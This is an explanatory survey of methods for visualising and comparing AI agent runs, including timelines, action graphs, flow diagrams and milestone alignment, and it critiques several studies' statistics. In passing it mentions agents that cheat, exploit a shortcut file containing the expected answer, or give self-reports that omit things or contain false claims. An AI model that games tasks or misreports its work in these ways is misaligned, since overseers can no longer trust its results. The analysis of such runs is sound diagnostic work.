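A state timeline shows the order in which an agent worked, which word clouds and embedding plots discard. Each run is a row that reads from left to right, with a coloured block for each state and sometimes a mark for each action. A state is a label for the agent's situation at a step, such as the web page it is on. The format is older than language model agents. *The Critical Role of Data Mining for Analyzing Real-World Event Sequences*, by Perer, Kwon and Verma, describes the same conventions in general tools for event data. These tools show time horizontally, stack timelines one above another, and give each type of event its own visual code.

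### Pages visited by a web agent

AgentDiagnose's navigation view uses web addresses as states and marks them with dots. Ou and colleagues show a failed run, openweb_351, whose blocks alternate between a login page and a search page. The agent had used the search page successfully earlier in the run, so they suggest that it may have mishandled the login page. A missing password, a rejected password and a button the agent couldn't find would all produce the same row, so the user still has to open one of the login steps to see what went wrong.

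Ou and colleagues say that backtracking and parallel exploration are also easy to identify in this view. They don't define how either looks, but invented rows might be as follows, with one letter per page:

| Pattern | Blocks | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Loop | S L S L S L S L | Moves between the search and login pages |
| Backtracking | H C P C Q | Tries product P, returns to the category page and picks Q |
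| Parallel exploration | R P R Q R T | Opens three products in turn from a page of results |

All three rows return to earlier colours. The loop is fairly easy to recognise because no new colours appear. Backtracking and exploration differ mainly in whether the agent gave up on the first product or always meant to compare several, and only the reasoning text might reveal that. On 30 runs, the scores AgentDiagnose's language model judge gave for backtracking and exploration had a correlation of only 0.39 with human scores, the lowest of the five qualities it grades. Ou and colleagues didn't test whether people do better with the timeline.

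### Commands issued by a coding agent

A coding agent working at a command line has no web address, so its timeline needs another kind of label. Kawamoto, Higo and Kula (2026), in *Agent ATO*, use the type of command. Their tool reads logs from a coding agent called Pi and draws one rectangle for each model response, together with the tool calls it triggered. Below the full row, it repeats the row four times:

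| Filtered row | Colour | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Blue | `ls`, `find` |
| Reading | Green | `cat`, `git diff` |
| Writing | Red | `edit`, `rm` |
| Execution | Yellow | Tests, builds, scripts |

Each copy colours one type and leaves the other rectangles grey, so the user can see where in the run the edits or tests happened. If one response triggered both an edit and a test, its rectangle gets a blended colour, which hides their order. The user can select several consecutive rectangles and search for the same sequence elsewhere in the run, for example to find every edit followed by a test. A graph underneath shows the tokens the model wrote separately from those in tool results.

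Kawamoto and colleagues ran the agent ten times on each of two real software issues. The first was a bug in Immich, a photo manager, that returned an album to its old order after the user opened a photo. Four of the ten runs took a similar approach to fixing it, and the paper compares two of them. In one, red rectangles alternated with yellow ones, which turned out to be tests. In the other, the agent made several edits without running anything to check them. In the run with tests, several steps separated the first edit from the first test, but later tests immediately followed their edits. The researchers infer that the agent first had to work out how to run a relevant test, and suggest telling it to do so early.

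The second issue was an unnecessary scrollbar in Metabase, a data analysis tool. Two runs used many tokens for different reasons. In one, the agent kept reconsidering which fix to use in a single long reasoning text, while in the other it read large files. The first agent could be prompted to settle on a fix, and the second to read only part of a file.

These cases show that the rows can help a reader find a difference worth examining. They don't show that the agent habitually skips testing, because the paper doesn't report how many of the ten Immich runs did so. It also doesn't assess whether the runs succeeded, so the untested edits may have been correct. Kawamoto and colleagues had not yet tested whether using the tool takes less effort than reading raw logs, or how accurate its labels are.

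The labels matter most when a colour is missing. *A Time-Based Visualization for Agent-Based Codebase Interactions*, a longer account of the tool, lists the labelling rules. `sed -n` counts as reading, which avoids an error in Graphectory's published rules. But `npm install` counts as execution, so a yellow rectangle after an edit may not be a test. The list has no entry for `go test`, Go's standard test command, so an agent that tested a Go project thoroughly could appear never to have tested it.

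### Steps or minutes

The horizontal axis in Agent ATO shows order only. *A Survey of Approaches for Event Sequence Analysis and Visualization* (2022) distinguishes such sequence charts from sequence-duration charts, which also show how long each event lasted. The choice matters a great deal when one step is slow. Suppose a run has 20 steps and takes 35 minutes, 30 of which go to a single test:

| Axis | Width of the test | Average width of each other step |
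|---|---|---|
| Steps | 5% | 5% |
| Time | 86% | 0.75% |

On a row 800 pixels wide, the time axis leaves about six pixels for each of the other 19 steps, so the agent's decisions are barely visible.

A time axis is still the right choice for finding out why an experiment took so long. It is worse for comparing behaviour, because the duration of a step also depends on the test suite and the server load, so two runs with identical actions can look quite different. A step axis removes that variation but gives a 30-minute wait the same width as a file listing. Drawing one row for each axis, one above the other in the same colours, provides both views.

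### Sorting and aligning the rows

Shared patterns are hard to see when a viewer stacks many rows in arbitrary order. Sorting by length, by the step of the first edit or by the final state puts similar runs next to each other. Rows can also be grouped by outcome, preferably within the same task, to separate solved runs from failed ones. The guide to ggseqplot, an R package for drawing sequences such as employment histories, shows how to make each panel's height proportional to the number of rows in its group, so that readers can compare group sizes.

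Even after sorting, the same event appears at different positions in different rows. If one agent makes its first edit at step 6 and another at step 19, a reader who wants to know what agents do after that edit has to find it in each row. Alignment shifts the rows sideways so that the chosen event falls on one vertical line, and the axis then shows the number of steps before or after it.

Wang, Plaisant and colleagues, in *Aligning Temporal Data by Sentinel Events* (2008), measured the benefit. They built a viewer for medical records and tested it on 20 people from universities, using invented records of graduate students. Each participant did the tasks with and without alignment:

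| Task | Effect of alignment |
|---|---|
| Count students who submitted a paper within a month after their dissertation proposal, among 5 records | No significant difference in time |
| The same, among 20 records | 65% faster, with fewer errors |
| Count students with at least three papers between proposal and defence | No significant difference in time |
| Find the most common event within a month of a student's first paper | 62% faster |

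Alignment therefore helped when there were too many records to take in at once and the question concerned one event. It probably helped less with the third task because that task involved two events, and aligning the proposals leaves the defences scattered along the timeline.

The viewer removes records that lack the chosen event, which would be a serious problem for agent runs. For example, aligning the Immich runs at the first test after an edit would remove the run that never tested its edits. A trajectory viewer should show such runs in a separate group, or at least count them. Alignment at a named event also can't match steps that achieved the same thing through different actions.

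### Shares of runs in each state

With thousands of runs, a common alternative is to replace the rows with a stacked bar at each step. If $n_t$ runs are still going at step $t$ and $c_t(s)$ of them are in state $s$, the height of that state's band is

$$p_t(s) = \frac{c_t(s)}{n_t}$$

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) give an early example for agents in *SWE-agent*. They counted GPT-4 Turbo's actions at each turn in the 286 runs where it solved a SWE-bench issue. The agent always started by searching or by creating a file, usually to reproduce the bug. In 156 runs, it began by creating a file, editing it and running Python. From turn 5 onwards, editing and running Python were the two most common actions.

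Half of these runs had finished by turn 12 and three quarters by turn 18, so the bars for later turns are shorter because fewer runs remain. In a second version, Yang and colleagues divided each count by the number of runs that lasted at least that many turns. Editing is then the most common action at every turn from 5 to 31 except turn 30. But from turn 19 on, the shares are based only on unusually long runs, at most about 70 of the 286.

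Runs that end early can create a change in behaviour that never happened. In this invented example, 60 of 100 runs end after step 10, while the other 40 continue editing:

| | Step 10 | Step 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs still going | 100 | 40 |
| Runs editing | 40 | 40 |
| Editing, as a share of runs still going | 40% | 100% |
| Editing, as a share of all runs | 40% | 40% |

The first share jumps from 40% to 100% although no agent changed what it was doing. Dividing by all 100 runs and drawing "finished" as another state removes the jump. Splitting that state into "solved" and "failed" is better, because the two kinds of run tend to end at different times. In Yang and colleagues' data, solved runs had a median of 12 steps, while unsolved ones averaged 21. A chart that combined them would increasingly reflect failed runs at later steps. If an analyst prefers to divide by the number of runs still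 going, the chart should print $n_t$ below the bars.

Shares also don't show what individual runs did. If half the runs only read files and the other half only edit them, every bar is half reading and half editing. The bars look the same if every run alternates between the two, with half the runs starting on reading and half on editing.

### Stretching runs to the same length

Another way to handle unequal lengths is to plot every run on a scale from 0% to 100% of its length. *Trajectory shapes* (2026), a blog post from the software firm nilenso, does this for 730 runs each by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on SWE-Bench Pro, another set of software issues. Sonnet started editing about 35% of the way through and GPT-5 at about 50%. The post concludes that Sonnet starts early and works out the solution as it goes, while GPT-5 reads first.

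The runs had different lengths, though, and multiplying the percentages by the average lengths gives a rather different picture. The table includes a second comparison from the post, in which newer models worked with a human maintainer who asked for an analysis before any changes:

| Runs | Average steps | First edits, by percentage | First edits, approximate step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, benchmark | 77.5 | 35% | 27 |
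| GPT-5, benchmark | 59.5 | 50% | 30 |
| Opus 4.5 and 4.6, with maintainer | 30.9 | 47% | 15 |
| GPT-5.4, with maintainer | 40.6 | 63% | 26 |

The last column is rough because a product of averages can differ from the average step of the first edit. Even so, Sonnet and GPT-5 seem to have started editing after a similar number of steps. They differed more after that point, with Sonnet taking about 50 further steps and GPT-5 about 30. Many of Sonnet's were verification steps. It took about three per edit, while GPT-5 took one for every three edits.

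For the second comparison, the post suggests that the request for analysis probably lengthened the period before editing. The first edits moved from 35% to 47% of the way through a run for the Claude models, and from 50% to 63% for the GPT models. Counted in steps, however, that period became shorter for both. The models and the harness had also changed, so neither measure isolates the effect of the request.

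Stretching is still useful for seeing how an agent divides its effort, as long as readers can also see how long the runs were. nilenso's companion page, *Trajectory Analytics*, includes a curve showing the share of runs that finished within a given number of steps. A thin verification band could mean that many runs had no verification or that every run had a little, so a separate count is needed to show that about 40% of GPT-5's benchmark runs had none. The charts also leave out failed tool calls, which made up about 20% of GPT-5's steps.

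### What a block can conceal

A web address is a convenient state because every log contains it, but it does not fully describe the agent's situation. A shopping cart may have the same address whether it is empty or full, and a form may reload at the same address with an error message. The timeline then shows one unbroken block even though the agent's situation has changed. Similarly, when the timeline alternates between two colours, the agent may be getting a different error on each visit, and so may be making progress.

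The reverse error can hide a loop. Some sites add a session number to the address, so each visit to the same page gets a new colour and the agent seems to explore. Deleting everything after the question mark often fixes this, but the right rule depends on the site, because on many sites that part also contains the search terms, and deleting it merges searches for different products.

Commands have similar problems. The same test command tests different code after each code change, and phase labels mark only the first change.

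Neighbouring blocks may also be unrelated. A test run straight after an edit may cover a different part of the program, and the edit may depend on a file the agent read 30 steps earlier. Showing these dependencies requires explicit links between actions, as in a dependency graph.

### Too many rows and too many colours

A screen 1,000 pixels high can't give each of 4,000 runs its own line. The ggseqplot guide warns that rows in large plots overlap and mislead the reader, and an older edition says the problem arises at several hundred cases. Software can process more sequences than people can see in a plot. In tests for *ParcoursVis* (2025), a viewer called EventFlow handled about 20,000 sequences with a delay of a few seconds, though the paper adds that there are no reports of how well most such systems scale.

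One remedy, available in TraMineRextras' *seqplot.rf*, is to sort the sequences, divide them into equal-sized groups and draw one representative of each. This keeps common patterns in proportion but can easily drop a rare run, such as the only one in which an agent cheated. In an example from the ggseqplot guide, 12 representatives account for only about 37% of the variation among 100 family histories.

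Colours run out sooner than rows, because a web agent may visit hundreds of addresses and a reader can't tell that many colours apart. Replacing rows with a matrix of event types doesn't help much, because the matrix itself becomes too large, as *ICE* (2020) acknowledges. Having many types also makes similar rows harder to merge. *Visual Analysis of High-Dimensional Event Sequence Data via Dynamic Hierarchical Aggregation* (2019) mentions datasets with tens of thousands of types, where sequences vary too much to combine well. Grouping addresses into a few kinds, such as login, search and product pages, makes the colours readable again but hides which product the agent looked at.

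*Sequen-C* (Magallanes, Stone and colleagues, 2021) reduces the number of rows by clustering similar sequences, and the user chooses how many clusters to see. It compares the relative frequencies of events and ignores their order, so "abcde" and "deabc" have a distance of zero. For agents, this would group a run that edits and then tests with one that tests and then edits. A run that circles 20 times between login and search would also match one that visits each page once. For cases where order matters, Magallanes and colleagues suggest an edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into another. This would distinguish the runs in each pair.

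## Action graphs and flow diagrams

An action graph shows each action once and adds an arrow for every return to it, so repetition appears as a loop. In a timeline, each repeat is a separate block, and the reader has to notice that the blocks match. Flow diagrams merge many runs into bands, so a reader can take in thousands of runs at once but can't tell which runs took which path.

### Building a graph from a run

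Liu and colleagues draw one Graphectory graph per run. Each node is a distinct action, identified by its type and exact arguments. The node stores every step at which the agent took that action, with the outcome and observation each time. They create no nodes for reasoning texts, because these are hard to tell apart and would only make the graph bigger.

Temporal edges connect each action to the next one. Structural edges connect an action on one part of the project to an action on something inside it, such as a file in a folder or a block of code in a file.

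Suppose the Paginator run had continued after its failed test:

| Step | Action | Node | Phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search the core directory | A | Localization |
| 2 | Open paginator.py | B | Localization |
| 3 | Insert the new method | C | Patching |
| 4 | Run the pagination tests (one fails) | D | Validation |
| 5 | Correct the method | E | Patching |
| 6 | Run the pagination tests (all pass) | D | Validation |

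The six steps give five nodes and five temporal edges, A→B→C→D→E→D. The last edge returns to D and closes a loop. A structural edge also runs from A to B because the file is inside the directory.

The phases in order are LLPVPV, with one letter per visit rather than per node, so the test appears twice. Run-length compression replaces each unbroken stretch of one phase with a letter and a count, which gives $L_2PVPV$. Dropping the counts leaves LPVPV, the sequence the flow diagrams use.

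A run of $n$ steps has $n-1$ temporal edges, and the number of repeats is $n$ minus the number of nodes. The 15-step Django run has 13 nodes, so it contains two repeats: a failed edit that the agent tried again and a second look at the same file.

Since nodes depend on exact arguments, the graph can miss repetition. One agent viewed lines 2820–2850 of a file, then 2827–2850, then 2827–2900, which makes three nodes and no loop. A loop can also be ordinary debugging, as in the example above, where the agent ran the same test on different code.

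### What the graphs of 4,000 runs have in common

Liu and colleagues computed six measures from each graph: the numbers of nodes, temporal edges, structural edges and loops, the average loop length, and the largest number of structural edges leaving one node. They applied these to SWE-agent and OpenHands, each with DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Devstral-small and Claude Sonnet 4. Each of the eight agent-model pairs attempted all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified once.

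For most pairs, the graphs of unresolved issues were larger and had more loops. Graphs also grew with the time a human would need to fix the issue. But Claude, the strongest of the four models, produced some of the most complex graphs, and its resolved and unresolved runs differed much less. A big graph can therefore come from a hard issue, a stuck agent or an agent that checks its work.

Difficulty is a confounder here, because hard issues lead to both longer runs and more failures. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, examined 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the same 500 issues. Each agent's failed runs tended to be longer than its successful ones, but when different agents were compared on the same issue, failed runs tended to be shorter. Mehtiyev and Assunção acknowledge that the second comparison is also confounded, since stronger agents may simply take more steps.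 Comparing repeated runs of one agent on one issue would hold both difficulty and agent strength fixed, but neither study does this.

The structure of a run was a more consistent guide to success than its length. Agents that gathered context before editing and spent more effort on validation succeeded more often. In SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet took 37 actions on one Django issue and GPT-4 took 36. Claude made one edit to the source code and solved the issue, while GPT-4 edited repeatedly, produced 28 syntax errors and failed.

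A phase string would hide those errors. Mehtiyev and Assunção instead use 13 symbols that include the result of each action. In their notation, the last four steps of the Paginator run become P (an edit), Vf (a failed test), Pr (another edit to the same file) and Vp (a passed test).

### Phase sequences of resolved and unresolved issues

To find typical strategies, Liu and colleagues searched each group of runs for the longest phase pattern that occurs in at least 30% of them. Here are some of their results, with subscripts for the minimum length of a phase and superscripts for repetition:

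| Agent and difficulty | Resolved | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Devstral, easy | $L_2PV$ | $L_5(PV)^2$ |
| SWE-agent, DeepSeek-V3, medium | $LPV$ | $L(PV)^2$ |
| SWE-agent, DeepSeek-R1, easy | $LPV$ | $LPV$ |
| OpenHands, DeepSeek-V3, medium | $L_2PV$ | $L_2PV$ |
| OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4, easy | $L_4P(VL)^2$ | $L_8P(VL)^2$ |

They conclude that resolved runs follow coherent sequences while unresolved ones are repetitive or disordered. The first two rows fit this conclusion well, but in 6 of their 24 comparisons the order of phases is the same for both outcomes. The threshold is 30%, so up to 70% of the runs in a group may lack its "typical" pattern.

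The final phase separates the outcomes more clearly. Resolved runs almost always ended in validation, while unresolved ones often ended in localization or patching.

Liu and colleagues also flag shortcuts, such as going from localization to validation without an edit, and backtracks, such as returning from patching to localization. A backtrack after a successful edit may just mean that the agent reread its code, so they treat a backtrack as a sign of inefficiency only if the last action before the change of phase failed.

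### Nine patterns of wasted effort

The graphs can also be searched for specific faults. Liu and colleagues sampled 15% of the graphs, half from resolved issues, and looked for inefficiencies by hand. They found four patterns in localization and five in patching, then searched all the graphs for them:

| Pattern | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| RepeatedView | Returns to the same file or region |
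| ZoomOut | Enters the wrong folder or file and goes back up |
| Scroll | Views overlapping parts of one file |
| OverlyDeepZoom | Inspects file after file in one area before finding the place to edit, if it ever does |
| UnresolvedRetry | Makes several failed edits to a file with no later success |
| EditReversion | Undoes an edit that had worked |
| StrNotFound | Tries to replace text that isn't in the file |
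| NoEffectEdit | Replaces text with identical text |
| AmbiguousTarget | Tries to replace text that occurs in several places |

The most extreme case was a SWE-agent run with Devstral that tried to edit one file 183 times and reached its cost limit without success.

The patching patterns were more common in unresolved runs and in weaker models. The localization patterns were common in resolved runs as well, and Claude showed more of them than weaker models did. It is therefore risky to treat every pattern in the table as a fault, because rereading a file is sometimes a waste and sometimes how an agent avoids a mistake. Liu and colleagues give no error rate for the automated searches, so the counts are best used to choose which runs to read. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) describes a later tool, TraceProbe, that also searches coding runs for recurring faults, but does not claim that these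 faults explain why a particular run failed.

### Interrupting an agent when a pattern appears

Liu and colleagues then built the graph while the agent was working. Their monitor checked for departures from the planned order of phases, repeated cycles of actions, and long stretches in one phase, such as five navigation steps without an edit. When it found a departure or a cycle, it removed the latest step from the record and sent the agent a message about the problem. When it found a long stretch, it kept the step and added advice.

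They tested this in SWE-agent with three models. From 153 problematic runs, they kept the 86 issues on which the problem recurred in at least two of three repeats:

| Model | Issues | Resolved without feedback | Resolved with feedback | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17 | 11.8% | 35.3% | 38.1 → 26.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | 8.7% | 21.7% | 41.4 → 28.3 |
| Devstral | 46 | 10.9% | 17.8% | 99.5 → 39.6 |

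The paper's headline range of 6.9% to 23.5% gives the gains for individual models, in percentage points. Its average gain of 11.9% matches the gain over all the issues pooled together, not the mean of the three models' gains, which would be 14.5. The percentages imply that the models resolved 9 of 86 issues without feedback and 19 of 85 with it. The totals differ because Devstral's figures with feedback fit 45 issues, not 46. The three models therefore resolved ten more issues with feedback, out of the 1,500 they attempted in the main study.

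Even that gain is probably overstated, because the two conditions counted successes differently. Without feedback, an issue counted as resolved only if the agent resolved it in every run that showed the problem, whereas with feedback, resolving it in a single run seems to have been enough. An agent that resolves an issue 30% of the time will succeed twice in a row only 9% of the time, so this difference alone could produce a large gain.

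The drop in repeated cycles, from 100% of issues to about 6%, has similar weaknesses. Every issue in the trial had shown cycles repeatedly, so any fresh run was likely to show some improvement. The monitor also deleted the steps that completed a cycle, which would automatically lower the count if Liu and colleagues measured the edited record. They describe 94.1% of the runs with feedback as no longer problematic, but this figure covers only cycles, and about 13% still departed from the plan.

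The trial does show that a program can detect these patterns during a run, with a delay of less than 10 milliseconds. Measuring the benefit of feedback would require equal numbers of new runs with and without it, judged by the same rule.

### Graphectory Viewer

Jyu and colleagues turned these graphs into an interactive tool. An action that occurs in two phases gets both colours, which settles a case the original definitions left open.

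On average, a log of 35,664 lines becomes a graph of 34.5 nodes and 49.6 edges. Most of this compression comes from showing each step as a node and hiding its text. Merging repeated actions reduces the size of the graph by only 14.7% on average. This reduction is largest for SWE-agent with Devstral, at 28.2%, which fits that agent's tendency to retry failed edits.

An arrowhead's size shows how much the agent wrote before the action it points to, which is a poor measure of the action's complexity.

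For a whole collection of runs, the viewer draws a flow diagram, also called a Sankey diagram. Each column is a position in the phase sequence, and the width of each band between columns is proportional to the number of runs that make that transition. Users can filter by outcome, hide phases, limit the number of columns and remove narrow bands. Removing narrow bands makes the diagram tidier but can hide the rare behaviour a user is looking for.

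In the original study, Liu and colleagues drew such diagrams for the first ten phase changes. Most runs began with localization. SWE-agent soon settled into alternating between patching and validation, while OpenHands had larger localization bars in later columns. The diagram merges consecutive steps in the same phase, so it can't show how long a run stayed in localization. The larger bars mean that OpenHands often returned to it.

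### Why a band can't be followed through a node

Imagine two runs. In the first, the agent reads the test, runs the tests and resolves the issue. In the second, it edits at once, runs the tests and fails. Now swap the endings:

| Band | Original runs | Endings swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Read the test → run tests | 1 | 1 |
| Edit at once → run tests | 1 | 1 |
| Run tests → resolved | 1 | 1 |
| Run tests → failed | 1 | 1 |

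The two diagrams are identical, although reading first led to success in one case and to failure in the other. Both runs pass through "run tests", and the diagram doesn't record which run took which path afterwards.

More runs don't help. If $a$ of $n$ runs begin by reading and $r$ of the $n$ end in success, the number $x$ that do both can be anything in the range

$$\max(0,\ a + r - n) \le x \le \min(a, r)$$

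If 60 of 100 runs begin by reading and 50 succeed, the number that do both, $x$, is between 10 and 50. The success rate after reading could therefore be anywhere from 17% to 83%. The rate after editing at once would be 100% in the first case and 0% in the second. A reader who sees a wide band from "read the test" and another to "resolved" will easily assume that they contain mostly the same runs.

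Any diagram that sums transitions between neighbouring steps has this problem. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026), for example, merges all the runs of a system into one workflow graph with a node for each recurring action. Lee, Tiňo and Styles (2026), in *Resolution limits for process comparison from event data*, calculated how much information such summaries lose. Five activities that each occur once can come in 120 orders, and describing how common each order is takes 120 numbers. A table of which activity directly follows which preserves only 20 independent numbers. A flow diagram with columns keeps more because it also records the position of each step, but it still does not show how each run reached a node.

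### Three repairs

The easiest fix is to filter by outcome, which Graphectory Viewer already supports, but users need the diagram for failed runs as well as the one for resolved runs. Suppose 60 runs began by reading and 40 by editing, and half of each group succeeded. The diagram for resolved runs would show 30 that began by reading and 20 that began by editing, which makes reading look better even though both have a success rate of 50%.

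Another option is to colour the bands by their history. If each full path from start to finish has its own colour, a reader can follow the runs through every node, as long as there are only a few paths. In *Hierarchical Sankey Diagram*, Porter, Murphy and colleagues tested a simpler version that colours each outgoing band by the node its members came from, and a second design that splits a node into separate copies, one for each incoming band. They asked 19 participants three questions about students' exam grades with each design. Participants answered 81% of the questions correctly with colours and 65% with split nodes, yet 14 of the 19 said they preferred split nodes. The questions weren't identical for the two designs, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The colours also trace members back only one column and become hard to read in narrow bands.

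The most thorough fix is to include the earlier steps in each node. "Run tests" becomes "run tests after reading" and "run tests after editing", and swapping the endings then changes the bands. *Representing higher-order dependencies in networks* (Xu, Wickramarathne and Chawla, 2015) develops this method for data such as shipping routes. Ships that reach Singapore from Shanghai tend to continue to Los Angeles, while those from Tokyo tend to continue to Seattle. A network with a single Singapore node mixes the two groups, so both destinations look about equally likely for every ship.

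Their method adds longer histories only where they affect the next step. Ships' movements depended on up to five previous ports, and people's movements between web pages on up to three previous pages. In the ordinary network, a simulated ship returned to the same port after two steps 10.7% of the time, compared with more than 40% in the network with histories. An ordinary transition graph could similarly understate how often agents go back and forth between two pages or two phases.

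When every node includes history, the numbers of nodes and edges grow quickly with the length of the sequences, as *Beyond Connectivity* (2025) points out. Three phases give 6 possible pairs, 12 triples and 48 sequences of five, if no phase follows itself. Many of these would occur in only a few runs. For a single question, such as whether runs that start with reading succeed more often, a plain table of first phases and outcomes is easier to read than any of the repaired diagrams. The table should compare runs of the same tasks.

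### Linking actions by what they produce

Temporal edges link each step to the next, even when the two are otherwise unrelated. *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) instead links tool calls through the artefacts they produce and use, such as files, tables and returned values. Its graph has one kind of node for calls and another for artefacts.

The most reliable links in AgentTrails come from exact references. If one call creates a file and a later call has the file's name in its arguments, the tool connects them. It stores weaker clues, such as a shared value or search term, as candidate links. A language model can then propose changes to the graph, and the tool rejects any that refer to missing nodes or have an artefact used before it is created. Users can tell exact, candidate and model-proposed links apart, so they can check how much of a graph is guesswork.

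In one example, an agent calculated a transition frequency for a hypothetical hydrogen atom. The log lists the agent's calls one after another, while the graph shows several independent quantities feeding into one constant, which feeds two energy calculations that lead to the final answer. The graph lets a reader check whether the answer used the right inputs.

The exact rule will probably miss many links in coding runs. In the Paginator run, the test depends on the edit to paginator.py, but the test command mentions only "pagination". An agent can also read documentation and use what it learned in an edit without naming the source. A missing link is therefore weak evidence that two actions were independent.

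To combine several runs, AgentTrails merges calls with similar tools, inputs, outputs and positions in the graph into one node. It colours each node and edge by the runs that contain it, so the paths of a few runs remain traceable. Wu and colleagues compared the three highest-scoring runs of a gene analysis task this way. The best run took a direct route through the data, while the other two took detours. Wu and colleagues suggest removing such detours, but three runs can't show that the detours caused the lower scores. They have labelled 234 correct links in ten logs for testing, but they haven't yet reported accuracy or tested very long logs or large collections.

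### Labelling how thoughts, actions and results relate

*TraceView* adds the reasoning that Graphectory leaves out. Each step becomes three nodes, for the thought, the action and the result, and a person labels the relations between them using 12 labels, including "follow-up", "repetition", "contradiction" and "no influence". If a test fails and the agent uses the failure to plan a fix in its next thought, the link from result to thought is labelled "informative". If the agent draws the wrong conclusion from the failure, the label is "misinterpretation". A user can then display only the negative relations, or switch to a compact view with one node per step.

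This can reveal that an agent ignored a test result, which a phase diagram would show as normal validation. However, the labels connect only parts of the same step or neighbouring steps, so they can't link an edit to a file that the agent read 30 steps earlier. A "follow-up" from thought to action means only that the action is consistent with the thought.

The main obstacle is the amount of hand labelling. With five types of relation, a run of $n$ steps has up to $5n - 4$ pairs to label, or 146 for a run of 30 steps. *TraceView* cites an earlier study in which Bouzenia and Pradel labelled about 14,000 pairs in 120 runs. The first round of labelling took months. At the same number of pairs per run, the 4,000 runs in the Graphectory study would need more than 450,000 labels. Hand labelling is therefore practical only for a small set of runs already chosen by other means.

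## Finding where runs of the same task diverge

To find where a failed run diverged from a successful one, a researcher first has to decide which steps correspond. Matching them by number can fail, because at step 12 one agent may be testing its fix while another is still looking for the faulty file.

The first difference in the text is a poor guide to where runs meaningfully diverge. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, runs of the same task first differed within the first 1% of the log. For DeepSWE-preview in one harness, the median first difference came at the fifth token at the recommended temperature and at the 56th at temperature 0. The early difference between the two Paginator runs mattered, but most differences this early probably only change the wording.

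TraceProbe, the tool in *What Resolve Rate Hides*, matches actions instead of words. It aligns a failed run with a resolved run of the same task by finding the longest series of actions that occurs in both in the same order. If one agent searches, opens a file, edits and tests, and another searches, lists a folder, opens the file and tests, the series is search, open, test. The edit and the folder listing are the differences.

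Such differences may have little to do with failure. TraceProbe compared failed GPT-5.4 runs in the OpenCode and Codex harnesses with resolved runs from the other harness, and 95.0% differed noticeably in the files they worked on. The figure was nearly as high, 93.0%, in a comparison of the two harnesses that doesn't seem to have been limited to failed runs.

Runs can be aligned exactly when the environment records its own state, as Chung and colleagues' test websites do. Chung and colleagues define the bifurcation point as the last state that a successful and a failed run share before they diverge. The failed agent may then take a wrong branch, finish too early, or carry on when it should have finished. For most agents, the most common wrong branch was opening the wrong item's page. Ordinary websites and code repositories don't record states in this way, so other tools have to infer which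 steps correspond.

### Aligning runs at milestones

*InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) aligns runs at milestones called information nodes. A milestone such as "found the price of Microsoft shares" describes what an agent has obtained, regardless of how. One run might get the price from a web page at step 9 and another from a script at step 21, and the tool would treat them as having reached the same point.

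InconLens is for systems in which one model, the orchestrator, divides up a task and gives instructions to several worker agents. It proposes milestones in four steps:

1. It keeps the orchestrator's messages and sets aside the workers' logs, which contain far more detail.
2. It computes an embedding of each message and starts a new segment wherever the cosine similarity between neighbouring messages falls below a threshold.
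3. A language model summarises the segments, and the tool groups similar summaries into candidate milestones.
4. The developer confirms, renames, merges, splits, adds or deletes candidates.

Here is an invented series of messages, with a threshold of 0.6:

| Orchestrator's message | Similarity to the previous message |
|---|---|
| "Open Portfolio.csv" | – |
| "List the holdings in Portfolio.csv" | 0.83 |
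| "Find the current price of Nvidia shares" | 0.35 |
| "Try another site for the Nvidia price" | 0.80 |
| "Write a script that downloads the Nvidia price" | 0.52 |

The tool would start new segments at the third and fifth messages. The break at the third is right, because the system moves from the file to the price there. The break at the fifth only marks a change of method, so the developer would need to merge the last two segments. A lower threshold would avoid this error but might miss real milestones elsewhere. Yan and colleagues don't give the threshold they used, but they acknowledge that the segments are sensitive to it.

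Once the developer has settled on the milestones, a language model judges which ones each run reached. It also proposes which milestones depend on which others, and the developer can correct these links.

InconLens then draws a flow diagram with milestones as the nodes. A band is green if the runs in it succeeded at the transition, red if they failed and never recovered, and orange if they failed at first but succeeded later. Orange is useful because a final success rate hides the failures that an agent repaired. Clicking a band opens a row for each run, with blocks coloured by the worker that acted, and the user can go from there to the original log.

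### Five attempts to rebalance a portfolio

For the case study, one of the developers who had advised on the design examined five runs of Magentic-One, a Microsoft system with an orchestrator and four workers. The task was to read an investor's holdings and cash balance from two files, look up share prices and an exchange rate, and write a program that lists what to buy and sell. She settled on seven milestones: one for each file, three for prices, one for the exchange rate and one for the program.

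None of the five runs completed the task, but they failed at different milestones. Some had trouble finding the files. Others read the files and then got stuck looking for prices, with the web worker repeatedly searching the same sites. The runs that got further at this stage switched to writing scripts to download the data.

The flow diagram showed where the runs separated, and the rows of actions showed the change of method, but only the logs showed the reason. After repeated visits, the websites had required the web worker to pass a reCAPTCHA test, which is meant to keep out automated visitors, and the system could not handle it. The developer suggested that the orchestrator watch for stalled searches and change its method sooner.

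The diagnosis is plausible, and reaching it by reading five complete logs in order would have been slow. But no one tested the suggested fix, and because all five runs failed, "better" means only that a run reached more milestones. The runs may also not have been independent, since a website that has just received many automated visits could block the next one sooner. The expert interviews in the same paper used the same task, so they don't show whether the method works on other tasks.

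### When milestones don't fit

A coding agent such as SWE-agent has no orchestrator, so there are no high-level messages to divide up. For such systems, Yan and colleagues suggest asking the agents to report what they know and intend. This could work, but the reports might omit things or contain false claims, as reasoning texts do. An orchestrator's messages have a milder form of this problem, because a worker may never carry out an instruction such as "Find the current price of Nvidia shares".

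Milestones must also be common to several runs. This is reasonable for the portfolio task, where any honest solution needs the prices. In an open-ended research task, two good runs might share only "started" and "wrote a report", and finer milestones would each apply to a single run. Yan and colleagues accept this limit. The same requirement can hide a shortcut, such as a file that contains the expected answer. If only one run finds the shortcut, it is unlikely to become a milestone, and the diagram may just show a run that skipped several stages and succeeded.

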